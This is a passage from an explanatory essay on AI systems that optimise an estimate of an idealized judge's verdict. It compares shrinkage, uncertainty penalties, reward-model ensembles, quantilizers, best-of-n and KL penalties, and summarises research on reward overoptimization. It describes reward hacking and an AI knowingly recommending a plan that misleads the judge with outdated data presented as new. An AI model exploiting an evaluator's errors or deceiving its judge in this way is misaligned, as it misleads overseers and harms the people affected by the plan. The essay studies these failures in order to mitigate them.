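If scores run from 0 to 1, a single trick that scores 1 breaks this condition. An AI that aims at V has a reason to repair its estimator even if no estimator rewards the repair. Byrnes's reply is therefore more convincing for an AI that aims at V. For an AI that aims at S, the reply works only if improvements always arrive before the actor finds the next flaw.

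### A hypothetical judge misled by the plan

An AI that aims at an idealized judge's verdict V treats errors in S as a reason for caution. But Turner's Einstein is an idealized judge too, and Turner explicitly includes among his targets any AI that optimises an idealized grader's evaluations. If G(a) is how good plan a would really be, the gap between the AI's estimate and the plan's real value has two parts:

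S(a) − G(a) = [S(a) − V(a)] + [V(a) − G(a)]

An AI that aims at V has reason to find and remove the first part, the error e(a). But if the judge would overrate a plan, the overrating raises V, so the AI has the same reason to exploit it as a grader-optimiser has to exploit a flaw in S.

Suppose someone offers the flooded city a cheaper barrier, and the description presents forty-year-old measurements of the seabed as new. The planner would have no other information about the seabed, so even after two hundred years she would give the plan 9.5. The plan's real value is 1, because the barrier would collapse in its first storm. The AI knows all this and correctly predicts the verdict of 9.5. It has no estimation error to make it cautious, so it recommends the cheaper barrier over the wall.

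Someone who defines goodness as whatever an ideal judge would approve might answer that V and G can't differ, and that the planner was not an ideal judge because she was deceived. But designers can use this definition only if they can specify what counts as deception, and the specification would have to cover manipulation that consists entirely of true statements in a persuasive order.

A judge who never reads the plans, as in QACI, largely avoids this danger. Dai described another such judge in reply to Turner, who had allowed an exception for an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic civilisation would recommend, runs it and shuts itself down. Dai pointed out that a simulated civilisation acting as a grader could achieve the same result by working out the program, giving 1 to the plan "run this program, then shut down" and giving 0 to everything else. It could do this by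 comparing text, so no plan could persuade it of anything. Turner agreed that this would work if comparing text was enough. But he suspected that the civilisation would have to understand the AI's internal workings to check that the plan ran the recommended program and not a dangerous one written in another language. He tentatively concluded that the version without a grader was safer.

The AI's ignorance also gives some protection. To exploit a mistake by the planner, the AI has to predict that she would still be making it after two hundred years. If it expects that she would probably have uncovered the deception by then, dishonest plans have low expected verdicts. Better prediction of the planner reduces e(a), but it also weakens this protection by helping the AI find the cases where she would be wrong.

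### What training on the estimate rewards

Developers may want an AI to aim at the evaluator's verdict, V, but have only the estimator's score, S, to train it with. Suppose they give it 1,000 decisions and reward it with the estimator's score for the plan it chooses. In 980 decisions, the plan with the highest score also has the highest verdict. In each of the other 20, the estimator gives 9 to a plan whose verdict would be 1, and 6 to a plan whose verdict would be 6. An AI that aims at S chooses the first plan and gets 9 each time. An AI that aims at V and recognises the errors chooses the second and gets 6, so it earns 60 points less over the 20 decisions. If it doesn't recognise the errors, it earns the same reward as the AI that aims at S. Removing the 20 decisions would eliminate the penalty for aiming at V, but training would still not favour V over S.

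This does not prove that training on S produces an AI that aims at S. Turner emphasises that rewards shape how an AI makes decisions, and that the AI need not want the rewards. Foster thinks that an AI trained on human ratings to do backflips learned to do a backflip, not to track the raters' opinions. He also discussed agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent may learn to seek the coin or to run to the right, and both score equally well in training. Training on a judge's predicted verdicts could likewise produce an AI that aims at S, at V or at something else that happened to score well, such as making plans sound careful.

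In CoinRun, researchers can tell the goals apart by moving the coin. Developers can run a corresponding test with a predicted judge by giving the AI a plan it knows is overrated and seeing whether it takes the plan. They need to know the right answer, so they can only run this test on questions whose verdicts they can find out. An AI that understood the test might also avoid the overrated plan to earn higher scores later.

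Human psychology offers some reason to think that an imagined judge can guide an agent without giving it a motive to deceive the real one. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 essay, tries to make the case for approval-direction without relying on iterated amplification, the training method that Christiano hoped would produce it. It starts from a comparison Demski made in 2018. An agent that wants high readings from its utility function may edit the function, but an agent that scores plans with its current function will usually give a low score to the plan to edit it. Similarly, an agent that wants a person's future approval may brainwash her, but an agent that scores plans by what she would think of them now will usually give brainwashing a low score.

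In the essay's human example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could probably win it later by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of the plan itself, feels ashamed and usually drops it. The essay attributes this to a proposed reward system in the brain that makes people feel pleasure when they imagine the approval of someone they admire. People like Alex sometimes act honestly even when they are sure that nobody will ever find out.

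This protects the real Hugh from deception, but Alex acts on the Hugh he imagines, who corresponds to S. Alex could still persuade himself that Hugh would understand just this once. Turner describes someone doing something similar when he wants a golden laptop and dwells on how buying it would help the economy, so that the purchase appeals to his concern for others. Turner suggests that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resolve such conflicts between its values.

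The essay acknowledges that the AI would need a learned substitute for the human judge, because it might have to score billions of plans. It leaves open what happens when the substitute's verdicts differ from the real judge's. The substitute might also be unable to judge ideas that the real person wouldn't understand, such as a new kind of nanotechnology. A commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted from what is good, since the imagined person gives no feedback. The author replied that the essay was not a plan for aligning AI, and that he was studying what brains can do in the hope of finding one.

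## Penalising uncertainty

An AI that aims at the verdict still has to decide how far to trust an estimate it can't check. Shrinkage corrects the estimate, but only if the AI's prior is right. A blunter rule subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimate and picks the option with the highest value of

S(a) − k · u(a)

Here u(a) is the AI's reported uncertainty about option a, and k is a weight set by the designers. (This k is unrelated to the k in the shrinkage formula.) At k = 0 the AI applies no penalty for uncertainty, and a larger k makes it more cautious.

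### What the penalty guarantees

Let p(a) = k · u(a) be the whole penalty. Suppose the penalty is at least as large as the error on every option, so that S(a) is always within p(a) of V(a). Let c be the chosen option and a any other option.

1. The penalty covers the error on c, so V(c) ≥ S(c) − p(c).
2. The AI chose c for its penalised estimate, so S(c) − p(c) ≥ S(a) − p(a).
3. The penalty also covers the error on a, so S(a) ≥ V(a) − p(a), and therefore S(a) − p(a) ≥ V(a) − 2p(a).

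The verdict on the chosen option is therefore at least the highest V(a) − 2p(a) among all options. Step 1 also shows that the verdict is never below the penalised estimate.

Suppose the flooded city's AI estimates the sea wall's value at 6, with a penalty of 1, and the tidal barrier's at 9, with a penalty of 6. The penalised estimates are 5 and 3, so the AI builds the wall, which is worth at least 5. The barrier could be worth from 3 to 15. If it is worth 9, the city has given up between 2 and 4 points. The guarantee doesn't rule out this loss, because it ensures a good result only if some good option has a small penalty.

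Without a penalty, the same steps give only V(c) ≥ V(a) − p(a) − p(c). Since c could be any option, this guarantees a good choice only if the errors are small for every option. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove results of this kind for systems that learn from a fixed set of records, and link them to the optimiser's curse. One badly overrated option can lead the unpenalised rule to a bad choice, whereas underrating does little harm as long as at least one good option is not underrated. They expect the unpenalised rule to perform close to its worst case on most real tasks, because bad options vastly outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them.

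They also consider applying only a fraction α of the full penalty, which gives

V(c) ≥ V(a) − (1 + α) · p(a) − (1 − α) · (largest penalty on any option)

This guarantee is strongest at α = 1, but Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1, presumably because typical results matter as well as the worst case.

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a course of action from old records, with no chance to try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that a large enough penalty for uncertainty removes the part of the loss that comes from options that look good by chance. The rest of the loss comes from how poorly the records cover the best course of action, and a penalty can't remove it. For one standard class of problems, they prove that no method could do much better with the same records. Aouad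 and colleagues cite a similar result for reward models: under a condition on what the data cover, training on a pessimistic estimate succeeds where training on the best-fitting one can fail.

### The two groups of plans

In the search through 990 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, the errors had standard deviations of 0.5 and 5 respectively. Suppose the AI reports these figures as u. On average, the highest estimate is 3.62 among the familiar plans and 7.85 among the unfamiliar ones, a gap of 4.23. The penalties differ by 4.5k, so the best-looking familiar plan scores higher on average once k exceeds about 0.94. An unfamiliar plan can still score highest in a single search, so the designers would want a larger k.

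| Weight k | Unfamiliar plan wins, 1,000 plans | Average verdict, 1,000 plans | Unfamiliar plan wins, 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 0.5 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 44% | 1.8 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 7% | 2.7 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | under 1% | 2.9 | 64% |
| 4 | nearly 0% | 2.9 | 2% |

The weight on the uncertainty penalty has to increase with the number of plans searched, because a larger search finds plans with larger prediction errors. A weight of 2 works well for a thousand plans but fails for a million. Shrinkage doesn't need this adjustment if the beliefs it uses are correct.

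The guarantee is much weaker than the actual result here. At k = 4, the penalty covers all thousand errors about 94% of the time. The best familiar plan has an average verdict of 3.2 and a penalty of 2, so the guaranteed verdict is about 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, while the AI gets 2.9.

All of this depends on u. If the AI reports the same uncertainty for both groups, it subtracts the same amount from every plan, so the ranking doesn't change and the unfamiliar plan still wins 93% of the time, whatever the value of k.

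### Where the uncertainty figure comes from

When people have records of real outcomes, they can base the penalty on the number of records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review, covers two such penalties. The simpler one is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times a given action appears in the records for a given situation. The review describes this penalty as overly pessimistic and favours one that also shrinks when outcomes vary little. For a judge that nobody can run, n is zero for every option, so neither formula gives a usable penalty and the AI has to get u from another source.

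One source of u(a) is an ensemble, a group of predictors that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. The AI takes the average of their answers as S(a) and the spread as u(a). *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles use extra memory and computation, and looks for a measure that needs only one reward model. The spread reveals errors that come from a particular starting point or sample, but not errors that every member makes.

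Another measure of uncertainty is distance from the training data. The AI measures how much a plan differs from the known cases, or how far a policy departs from the recorded behaviour. This can flag a strange plan even if every predictor agrees about it, but it misses errors on ordinary plans. It also depends on how distance is measured, since a plan can be worded like a familiar one but differ in the way that matters to the judge. Buckman and colleagues show that penalising departures from recorded behaviour amounts to using a very crude estimate of uncertainty. Even with unlimited data, such a method may never find the best policy.

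A Bayesian AI can set u(a) to the standard deviation of V(a) under its posterior, the probabilities it assigns after seeing the evidence. This measure misses any error that the AI's hypotheses rule out. For example, the analyst who fitted a straight line to the benefits of a treatment would become certain of the line's slope with unlimited data. Her u would fall to zero at every dose, including the highest, where her prediction is badly wrong.

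The last method drops k. The AI keeps a set of models of the judge that fit the evidence, finds the lowest verdict that any of them predicts for each option, and picks the option for which this is highest. If one model in the set is right, the actual verdict can't be lower than that prediction. In Demski's example of two accounts of the judge's values, this worst-case rule chooses plan B and gets 0.5, whereas maximising the expected verdict led to plan A and a verdict of 0. But the designers still have to decide which models to include. A small set may leave out the correct model, and in a very large set, at least one model will predict a very low verdict for nearly every plan.

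### Errors that every predictor shares

Suppose five predictors all overrate plans with long environmental annexes. They score the barrier 8.9, 8.95, 9, 9.05 and 9.1, and its real verdict is 1. They score the wall 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7, and its real verdict is 6. The standard deviations are 0.07 for the barrier and 0.71 for the wall. With k = 2, the penalised estimates are 8.9 and 4.6. The penalty widens the barrier's lead from 3 points to 4.3 because the scores vary less for the barrier, which every predictor overrates by about 8 points, than for the wall, whose mean score is correct.

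Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the mathematics. Split predictor j's error on option a into a shared part h(a) and an individual part dⱼ(a):

eⱼ(a) = h(a) + dⱼ(a)

Suppose the parts are independent of one another and average zero across options. With J predictors,

variance of the average's error = Var(h) + Var(d) / J

expected disagreement = Var(d) · (J − 1) / J

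Adding predictors reduces the second term in the first line but doesn't change Var(h). Disagreement doesn't depend on Var(h). If both variances are 1, five predictors have an error variance of 1.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. If Var(h) rises to 9, the error variance rises to 9.2 and the disagreement is still 0.8.

No statistic computed from the panel's scores can detect h(a), the error the predictors share. If the true verdict were V(a) + h(a) and the predictors made only their individual errors, every score would be the same. The AI therefore needs evidence from outside the panel to tell whether the panel overrates long annexes or the judge really values them.

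Afrin and Shihab also bound what a search can exploit. Let v be the variance of the average's error, and suppose extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. If the AI picks the highest-scoring of n options, then apart from any offset common to all of them, the expected disappointment is at most

√(2v · log n)

and the expected regret is at most twice that. For v = 1 and a thousand options the bound is 3.7, while the earlier search with errors of this size had an average disappointment of 2.29. The bound also holds for a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided that the errors stay within the same limits given everything the search has seen. But v includes the shared error, so the AI can't work out the bound from its own predictors' scores.

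Real predictors share a lot of error. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three model families reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of reward models would reduce the variance only as much as about 1.8 independent ones.

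### Experiments with ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022) gave the first warning about language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. To measure the errors exactly, they replaced the people with a model whose preferences they knew. The correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Labelling the pairs on which the members disagreed most was no better than labelling pairs at random.

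Even so, the ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated. But much of the uncertainty in them reflected real variation in people's preferences, and a penalty has to be based on the uncertainty that comes from what the predictor hasn't learned. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got much better results. They repeated Gao's experiment with five small reward models instead of one, and used a larger model to supply the true scores. They compared three ways of combining the five scores, which were to take the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. When they chose the best of 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final true score by up to about 30% over a single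 reward model, and by up to about 75% when they mislabelled a quarter of the training data. With the mislabelled data, the true score still rose and then fell, as Gao had found, when they used the average, but not when they used the other two rules. When they trained the language model on the scores instead of choosing among its answers, these two rules reduced the decline but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

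Random mislabelling may suit ensembles, because it doesn't push every member towards the same feature. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

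Summaries chosen by an ensemble of reward models with varied pretraining beat the original language model's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. Subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's average score rarely improved on using the average alone, although it did slightly better for the smaller models on one task.

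Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that no ensemble prevented. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them short and removed their numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where a search tends to end up, because all the members extrapolate in the same way there.

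Afrin and Shihab directly compared the rules in 2026. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The best single reward model picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the plain average for 12, and both the penalised rule and the lowest-score rule for 13. A difference of one problem is well within chance, so the penalty showed no clear benefit over averaging. The test covered one task and one weak answer-writing model, and it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

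### Good new plans and the safety of doing nothing

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, observes that a pessimistic system avoids options it has little data on "even if the true value in those regions might be high". Systems that can experiment often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, because trying an unknown option teaches them about it. An AI that never sees the evaluator's verdicts can't learn about them by trying options, so it doesn't have this reason to favour uncertain ones.

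Rejecting unfamiliar plans did no harm in the two-group example because they were no better than the familiar ones. If unfamiliar plans instead have an average verdict of 5, and the AI knows this, the best-looking one has an average estimate of 12.85. At k = 3, a penalty of 15 reduces this to −2.15, while the best familiar plan has about 2.1. The AI picks the familiar plan more than nine times in ten and gets about 2.9. Shrinkage would pull the unfamiliar plan's estimate towards 5, reducing it to 5.3, and the AI would choose that plan. The penalty would therefore tend to miss major improvements, which are often unlike anything that came before.

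A penalty can also favour doing nothing. Suppose a disease is spreading. The AI predicts a verdict of −5 for doing nothing, with u = 0.2, and a verdict of 4 for a new vaccination programme, with u = 4. At k = 2 the penalised estimates are −5.4 and −4, so the AI vaccinates. At k = 3 they are −5.6 and −8, so it lets the disease spread. One answer is that doing nothing should have a larger u, since a judge's verdict on letting people die may be no easier to predict than her verdict on a vaccine. Another is to let a pessimistic agent consult a human mentor, which is a form of deferring.

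### A penalty on top of correct beliefs

If S(a) is already the correct expected verdict, choosing the highest S(a) gives the best average result, so a penalty that changes the choice can only lower that result or leave it the same. In the vaccination example, the AI loses 9 points by applying the penalty. The danger of a disaster does not justify the penalty either, because a judge whose scale suits averaging has already given disasters very low scores, and penalising the option again for being risky would count the same danger twice.

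The two corrections also differ in that shrinkage gives the AI's best guess about a plan's value, while the penalty gives a lower bound on it. For an unfamiliar plan from the original example with a raw estimate of 7.9, shrinkage lowers the estimate to 0.3, near that of the average plan, and a penalty with k = 3 lowers it to −7.1. If the raw estimate is −7.9, shrinkage raises it to −0.3, but the penalty lowers it to −22.9.

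The case for a penalty is that beliefs are often wrong and a penalty relies on fewer of them. An AI that thinks verdicts could be almost anything doesn't shrink its estimates at all, so it picks the unfamiliar plan. If it instead applies a penalty with the right u and k = 3, it picks the familiar plan without needing a belief about how widely verdicts vary. Shrinking and penalising both still require the right error sizes.

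### Setting the weight without verdicts

If errors are normally distributed and u is their true standard deviation, a reasonable weight is k = √(2 · log n), which covers every upward error among n options about nine times in ten. This weight is 3.7 for a thousand options and 5.3 for a million. But u may be wrong by an unknown factor. If the AI reports a u of 1 for the unfamiliar plans when the true standard deviation is 5, the weight needed for the familiar plan to score higher rises from 0.94 to about 8.5.

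Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable penalty weights worked about equally well, but they knew this because a larger model supplied true scores. Afrin and Shihab chose their penalty using mathematics problems with known answers. They also devised a test that uses answers of known quality to put an upper limit on the error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

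Designers could use another AI judge in place of the true verdicts, but that judge's own errors would look like errors shared by the whole panel. Two outside judges with independent errors would solve this in theory. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where no answer key could settle which judge was right.

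People can supply one-day verdicts, so designers could also choose a weight that covers the AI's errors in predicting them. That weight would not cover any change in the judge's opinion after the first day.

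## Limiting how hard the system searches

Shrinkage and uncertainty penalties both depend on knowing how large the errors are. Another kind of remedy restricts the search by keeping the AI close to behaviour that people already trust, so it seldom reaches badly overrated options, wherever they are.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, which is a trusted way of drawing options, such as a model of what a competent person would do. Write D(a) for the probability that this distribution produces option a. The quantilizer then makes its choice in three steps:

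1. It ranks the options by their estimates, S(a).
2. It keeps the top-ranked options that together have probability q under the base distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to D(a).

At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer approaches full maximisation over the options the base distribution can produce.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm a quantilizer can do. Let c(a) be any non-negative measure of the harm from action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks a.

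1. The options it keeps have a total base probability of q, so each is picked with probability D(a)/q. An option on the boundary may get less, and the rest get 0. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all options gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q

If the trusted person causes £1,000 of hidden damage per decision on average, a 10% quantilizer causes at most £10,000 per decision on average. The designers don't need to know what the damage is or which options cause it.

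No other rule gives a better guarantee of this kind than quantilization. *When to use quantilization*, a post that restates Taylor's theorems, explains that if a strategy raises some option's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, all the hidden harm might lie on that option. Among strategies that stay within this limit, the quantilizer has the highest average estimate.

When a quantilizer ranks options by predicted verdict, the natural error to bound is how far an option's estimate exceeds its actual verdict. Let L be the average of this excess under the base distribution, counting underrated options as 0. If the quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of that distribution, its average verdict is at least its average estimate minus L/q.

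### The two groups of plans

In the search through 990 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, let the base distribution give every plan the same probability.

| Fraction q | Chance of an unfamiliar plan | Average estimate | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (random choice) | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 4% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 16% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 30% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Full maximisation | 93% | 7.9 | 0.5 |

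Moderately restricting the search roughly triples the average verdict, without using any information about which plans are unfamiliar. That average is still well below the 2.9 that correct shrinkage achieves.

The bound is loose here. Unfamiliar plans make up 1% of the base distribution, so the bound allows a 10% quantilizer to choose them up to ten times as often, or 10% of the time. It actually chooses them 4% of the time. At q = 1% the bound is 100%, which is no restriction.

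Unlike the weight on an uncertainty penalty, q doesn't have to change as the search grows. A 1% quantilizer choosing among a million plans still picks an unfamiliar one about 30% of the time, whereas a maximiser almost always does. But its average verdict also stays at 1.8, while searching only the familiar plans would reach 4.3.

### Choosing the best of n samples

A simpler method is to draw n options from the base distribution and take the one with the highest estimate. A commenter on the introductory post *explained simply quantilizers* calls this almost as good. It has a similar guarantee. The method can return option a only if at least one of the n draws is a, which has probability at most n · D(a), so the expected cost is at most n times the base distribution's. In the two-group example, the best of 10 draws is an unfamiliar plan about 4% of the time, compared with 4% for a quantilizer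 with q at 10%. The best of 100 is an unfamiliar plan about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for a quantilizer with q at 1%.

If a policy picks option a with probability P(a), its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution D is the average of ln(P(a)/D(a)) over the options it picks. To calculate it for best-of-n, suppose no two options tie and each is very rare. Let u be an option's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

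1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n · uⁿ⁻¹.
2. The divergence is therefore the average of ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹), which is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u.
3. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 for ten draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 12.8 for a million, so a modest increase in the permitted divergence allows a much larger search. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In their example, a policy has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With more draws, selection almost always returns the better output, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value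 grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the draws.

A small n doesn't guarantee a good result. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) varied n from 2 to 48 samples on MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions have known answers. As n grew, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising while accuracy declined. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates this kind of failure, but acknowledges that the variant may be too conservative in practice.

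### Penalising divergence from a trusted policy

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for divergence from the original model. The new policy P maximises

E_P[S] − β · KL(P, D)

where KL is the divergence and β is a weight the developers choose. The best policy under this rule gives each option a probability proportional to D(a) · exp(S(a)/β).

Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the ranking of the estimates, but this rule also uses their size, so an enormous overestimate can make a plan far more likely to be picked. If 1% of an unlimited pool of plans are unfamiliar, as before, the rule picks an unfamiliar plan 18% of the time at β = 2 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 1.

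The penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average estimate and almost no divergence from the base policy, while its average verdict is no better. Suppose the base policy's estimates exceed any large x with probability 1/(2x²), and the extreme ones are pure error. A new policy could behave exactly like the base policy 99% of the time and pick an option with an estimate above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. This would raise the average estimate by about 20, with a divergence of only 0.09. If it instead picked an option above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 choices, the average estimate would still rise by about 20, but the divergence would fall to 0.00016.

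If the errors are normally distributed, options that extreme are so rare under the base policy that the divergence of such a policy would grow with the threshold instead of shrinking. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and the verdicts are light-tailed too, relaxing the penalty raises the average verdict without limit. This result is the counterpart, for this penalty, of Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorem about light-tailed, independent errors.

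The penalty fails in the heavy-tailed case because divergence is an average over everything the policy does. The policy with a divergence of 0.09 makes some options 20,000 times as likely as before. A 1% quantilizer can't make any option more than 100 times as likely, so its bound on expected harm holds however heavy the tails are.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β is more likely to increase both the estimate and the divergence, which may still improve the verdict. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence to a fixed limit. They also note that bounding the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

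Capping helped in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), where a reward model guided a language model's choice of each token, or fragment of text. With strong guidance and no cap, the reward rose, but GPT-4 judged fewer than 40% of the answers to be at least as good as the ones it compared them with. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented the decline. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes adjusting the search to the distribution of scores, favouring high scores more strongly when the distribution's tail is light than when it is heavy. An AI can do this without seeing any verdicts, but it can't tell from the shape of the distribution how much of a high score is error.

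### How much divergence the data can support

Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for setting the limit on divergence, which they call the budget, K. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain over the base policy is at most

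σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The bound has two parts because both the budget and the data limit the gain. Even a policy chosen with full knowledge of the true rewards could not gain more than σ√(2K) within its budget. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so they can't be used to identify anything better than the best of those.

In theory, the search budget K should grow like ln(pM), where p is the fraction of answers that are relevant and M is the number of comparisons. If 1% of answers are relevant, 10,000 comparisons give a budget of about 4.6, and a million give about 9.2. For best-of-n, these budgets correspond to roughly 270 and 27,000 samples, so the number of samples can grow in proportion to the data. These figures are only a guide, because the theory gives the rate of growth more reliably than the exact budget.

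The predicted gains still fit the results when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exponential rule above. The true scores were visibly skewed in four prompts they examined, so the model doesn't seem to need exactly normal rewards. But these fits concern the highest gain reached with each amount of data, which the researchers found using the gold model's scores. A developer without true scores has to rely on the formula to set K. If the comparisons come from people who thought for a day, the resulting budget applies only to predicting one-day judgments.

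### What the base distribution has to provide

A quantilizer multiplies the risks of its base distribution. If people cause a disaster in one decision in 10,000, a 1% quantilizer may do so in one in 100. A record of 500 human decisions without a disaster would not rule out a human rate of one in 10,000, or even one in 1,000.

The base distribution also has to assign probabilities sensibly. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* asked whether a superintelligence could fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. It could if the quantilizer gave every item on a list equal weight. If the weights come from a model of what people do, the variations only share the probability that people would take an action of that type. For the same reason, a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its task to a maximiser if people would rarely do so.

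*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when designers know only the average error under the base distribution. Suppose that, out of 100 equally likely plans, an estimator overrates the ten top-ranked plans by 50 each, underrates ten others by 50 each and is right about the rest. Its average error is 0, but a 10% quantilizer always picks a plan overrated by 50. Carey proves that if plans can be underrated without limit, the average error gives a guarantee only for pure imitation. Measuring L avoids this problem because underrated plans can't cancel overrated ones. But L is 5 in this example, so the bound still allows the full disappointment of 50.

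Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a standard learning agent leaned until it fell over. Carey built the quantilizers by imitating only the highest-scoring human runs. The quantilizers beat the standard agents on all three tasks, but only one, with q = 1% on the hopping task, clearly beat imitating all the human runs. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Most of the protection in these experiments therefore came from copying people rather than selecting by score.

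### Rare plans and long series of choices

The limit that protects against rare disasters also keeps rare successes unlikely. If people would propose a particular cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer proposes it at most once in ten million, however high the cure's estimated score. People can't use this method to get ideas they would almost never have themselves unless they first find a base distribution that produces such ideas more often.

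Repeated choices weaken the protection. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and people would take each one 10% of the time. They would complete the series once in ten billion attempts. If each action ranks in the top tenth at its step, a 10% quantilizer applied at every step takes all ten every time, because it makes each action ten times as likely and those factors multiply. Designers could instead apply the quantilizer once to whole plans, which would limit the chance of this series to at most one in a billion. But the AI would then have only one selection from the top tenth with which to improve all ten decisions. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

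### Choosing q without seeing verdicts

In the two-group example, a q of about 2% gives the best average verdict, but the average estimate keeps rising as q gets smaller. The designers therefore cannot tell from the estimates where to stop.

The designers could choose the q with the best guarantee, which is the average estimate minus L/q. The average upward error here is about 0.22, and the best guarantee is a verdict of 0.6, at a q between 25% and 30%. This choice is cautious, since the AI would average about 1.0 there and could reach 1.9 at q = 2%. By the same calculation, the designers would choose a q of about 3% if they believed L was ten times smaller, and would imitate the base distribution without any selection if they believed it was ten times larger.

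Designers can measure L by running the judge on a random sample of ordinary options, which is easier than finding its errors on extreme ones. The sample has to be large enough to include rare, large errors, since the unfamiliar plans in this example are only 1% of the total but contribute about a tenth of L. If nobody can run the judge even on ordinary options, designers have to guess L to choose q.

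## Deferring when the estimate is unreliable

Uncertainty penalties and limited search change how the AI chooses, but the AI still makes every choice itself. When it can't trust its estimates, it could instead defer. Since nobody can run the idealized judge, the AI has to defer to something else:

- **A live human.** The AI describes its plan to a person, who can approve or veto it today.
- **A longer deliberation that still falls short of the full one.** A panel might study the plan for a month, or the AI might spend more computing time on predicting the judge.
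- **A safe default.** The AI does something its designers chose in advance, such as keeping the current policy or switching itself off.

A default takes up nobody's time. The designers also chose it before the search began, so the search has not selected it for an upward error in its estimated value. But a default can still be a bad choice. Switching off, for example, is dangerous for an AI that is steering a lorry. A person or a panel can provide new evidence about V(a), although neither reaches the verdict the full deliberation would.

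### When more judgment is worth its cost

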